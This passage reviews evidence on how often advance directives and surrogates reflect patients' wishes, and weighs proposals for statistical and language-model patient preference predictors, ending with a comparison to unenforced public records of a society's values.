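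Most people never write an advance directive. *Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive* (2017) combined 150 studies of 795,909 people and found that 36.7% had done so. Those who do may not tell their doctors. According to *Advance Care Planning*, patients have left directives in safe deposit boxes, in gloveboxes and on their refrigerators. *Advance Care Planning Must Advance Forward* gives an older estimate that as many as three-quarters of doctors whose patients had directives did not know about them. If both figures applied to the same patients, about 9% would have a directive that their doctor knew of.

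A document that reaches the doctor often doesn't cover the patient's situation, and hospital records can also be wrong. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

When researchers compare wishes with treatment, the results look better. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* reviews one study in which 83% of patients who had asked for limited care and 97% of those who had asked only for comfort received care in line with their wishes. An older study found that 11% of patients whose directives refused cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) received it anyway. But only 5% of its 401 patients had directives, so the 11% can represent only about two people.

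High overall agreement between care and patients' wishes can hide failures where they matter most. Few of the patients in *Concordance of End-of-Life Care With End-of-Life Wishes* received CPR against their wishes, mainly because few received CPR. Among those who received it, 37.9% had not wanted it. Of the patients who wanted to die at home, 57.1% did.

Agreement also doesn't show that the document caused the treatment. *A randomised controlled trial of an advance care planning intervention* tested this with patients who had incurable cancer. Among those who had help planning, 75% had a documented wish about CPR that doctors followed, compared with 23% of the others. Yet the trial found no difference in end-of-life care between the groups, and no patient received CPR. The trial counted patients with no documented wish as failures, so planning could raise the success rate by producing more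 documents. Doctors may already have been avoiding CPR for nearly all such patients, in which case the documents could have changed little.

Other research is consistent with this trial. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports Morrison and colleagues' summary of the research, which found no evidence that advance care planning influences medical decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

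Part of the trouble may be that patients' wishes vary. In the 15 best studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients who changed an answer rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra round of questions, but the length of the study made no detectable difference. Fifteen studies are too few to be sure, but this pattern fits day-to-day fluctuation better than a steady move away from the directive. If so, an old directive may be little worse than a new one, though either might record what the patient thought on an atypical day.

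Doctors may not follow a patient's wishes even when a person is responsible for enforcing them. *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment* studied 363 incapacitated patients, each with a surrogate (a relative or other person who made decisions for them), and found that 46.6% received at least one treatment that conflicted with the surrogate's stated goal. The surrogates did not have enough power to make doctors follow those goals.

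A form called a POLST, which Oregon introduced in 1991, comes closer to enforcement. The patient completes it with medical staff, a doctor signs it, and other staff must then follow it as a medical order. It stays in her medical records, where staff can find it. But it suits people whom doctors expect to die within a year, and it records wishes about treatments they may need soon. If doctors follow it more often than an ordinary directive, the reason might be that its instructions are recent and specific as well as binding.

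### How well relatives know

When there is no usable directive, surrogates usually have to judge what the patient would have wanted. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that surrogates correctly predict whether a patient would accept or refuse treatment 54% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

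Talking with the patient beforehand seems to help surrogates less than one would expect. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which earlier discussion did not significantly improve surrogates' accuracy, and surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law. A small 1994 study of 50 pairs did find that surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences. But *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, without making their answers more accurate.

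Some surrogates decide by what they think is good for the patient instead of trying to predict what she would choose. Even people who love her and have nothing to gain from misreading her wishes may do this. In one survey, mainly of educated white American women, 78% focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

### Predictors that advise and do not decide

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and see how their answers varied with age, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose.

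*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested the idea on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its three models predicted whether someone would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. The best was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. This is useful, but how impressive it is depends on how evenly people's answers divide. If 65% of them wanted CPR, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

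Earp and colleagues want to build a personalised version by training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records, interviews and other writing. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox had criticised this proposal, partly because language models give inconsistent answers, but they also helped to develop the Swiss predictor, whose results Earp and colleagues find encouraging. Earp's group would use their model only as evidence, and relatives and medical staff would remain responsible for the decision. The model could also draft a directive for someone still able to read and correct it, which would turn the prediction into a record she had approved.

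They cite Park's simulations of Americans and suggest that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But those simulations matched only about 69% of people's actual answers, close to the surrogates' 68%, although the questions were different. Nobody has yet shown that a personalised language model can predict medical choices much better than a relative can.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model would fail even as an adviser. If a patient has said what she wants, people should read her words. If she hasn't, the model will answer from patterns in other people's writing, and its answer would look as personal as one based on her own words.

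Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. For most of her life, Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support was a sin. She recently told a friend that she had doubts, but kept them from her family. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view she had expressed most often. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would instead show Alice's statements on both sides, with their dates and contexts, and leave her relatives and doctors to interpret them. This resembles LawZero's practice of storing a preference as something a particular person said at a particular time.

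Marchegiani's argument is convincing when a patient has made a few clear statements, but weaker when the evidence is hundreds of small clues that would each mean little to a relative. A predictor might combine them better than a tired and frightened family, and researchers can test whether it does. The search tool also has to interpret what it finds. In Marchegiani's sample output, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears among the evidence against life support, but many donors would want doctors to keep treating them. And because the tool displays private messages word for word, it could reveal an affair to the patient's family.

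If either system is only advisory, its influence is uncertain. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. The other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Conversely, some critics of Earp and colleagues worry that families will find it hard to resist a number that appears to answer an agonising question. The same prediction could therefore have no effect on one family's decision and determine another's.

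### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A directive records one person's wishes, while Bowling Green's record contains the views of thousands of people who disagree with one another. An official there who departs from one resident's wishes may be following another's, so a low rate of compliance would be harder to interpret than in a hospital.

Patients also lose the ability to defend their wishes just when those wishes matter. Residents whom a council ignores can protest, go to court or vote for someone else. An unenforced public record may therefore have more influence than an unenforced directive, at least while its contributors are alive. Over the periods that Finnveden and his co-authors consider, no contributor would be alive to object.

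Many directives fail because no one can find them, and computers could largely solve that problem. Computers would help less when instructions are vague or readers prefer their own judgment. Those readers are usually relatives and doctors, most of whom want to help the patient. Some surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, but the studies of directives barely test what happens when the reader stands to gain from misreading. A government or company that controlled a society's record could gain a great deal from misreading it.

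Hospital studies also cannot test the main benefit of leaving a record unenforced, which is avoiding lock-in. A doctor who follows an outdated directive may do terrible harm to one patient, but other patients can still write different directives and a legislature can still change the law.
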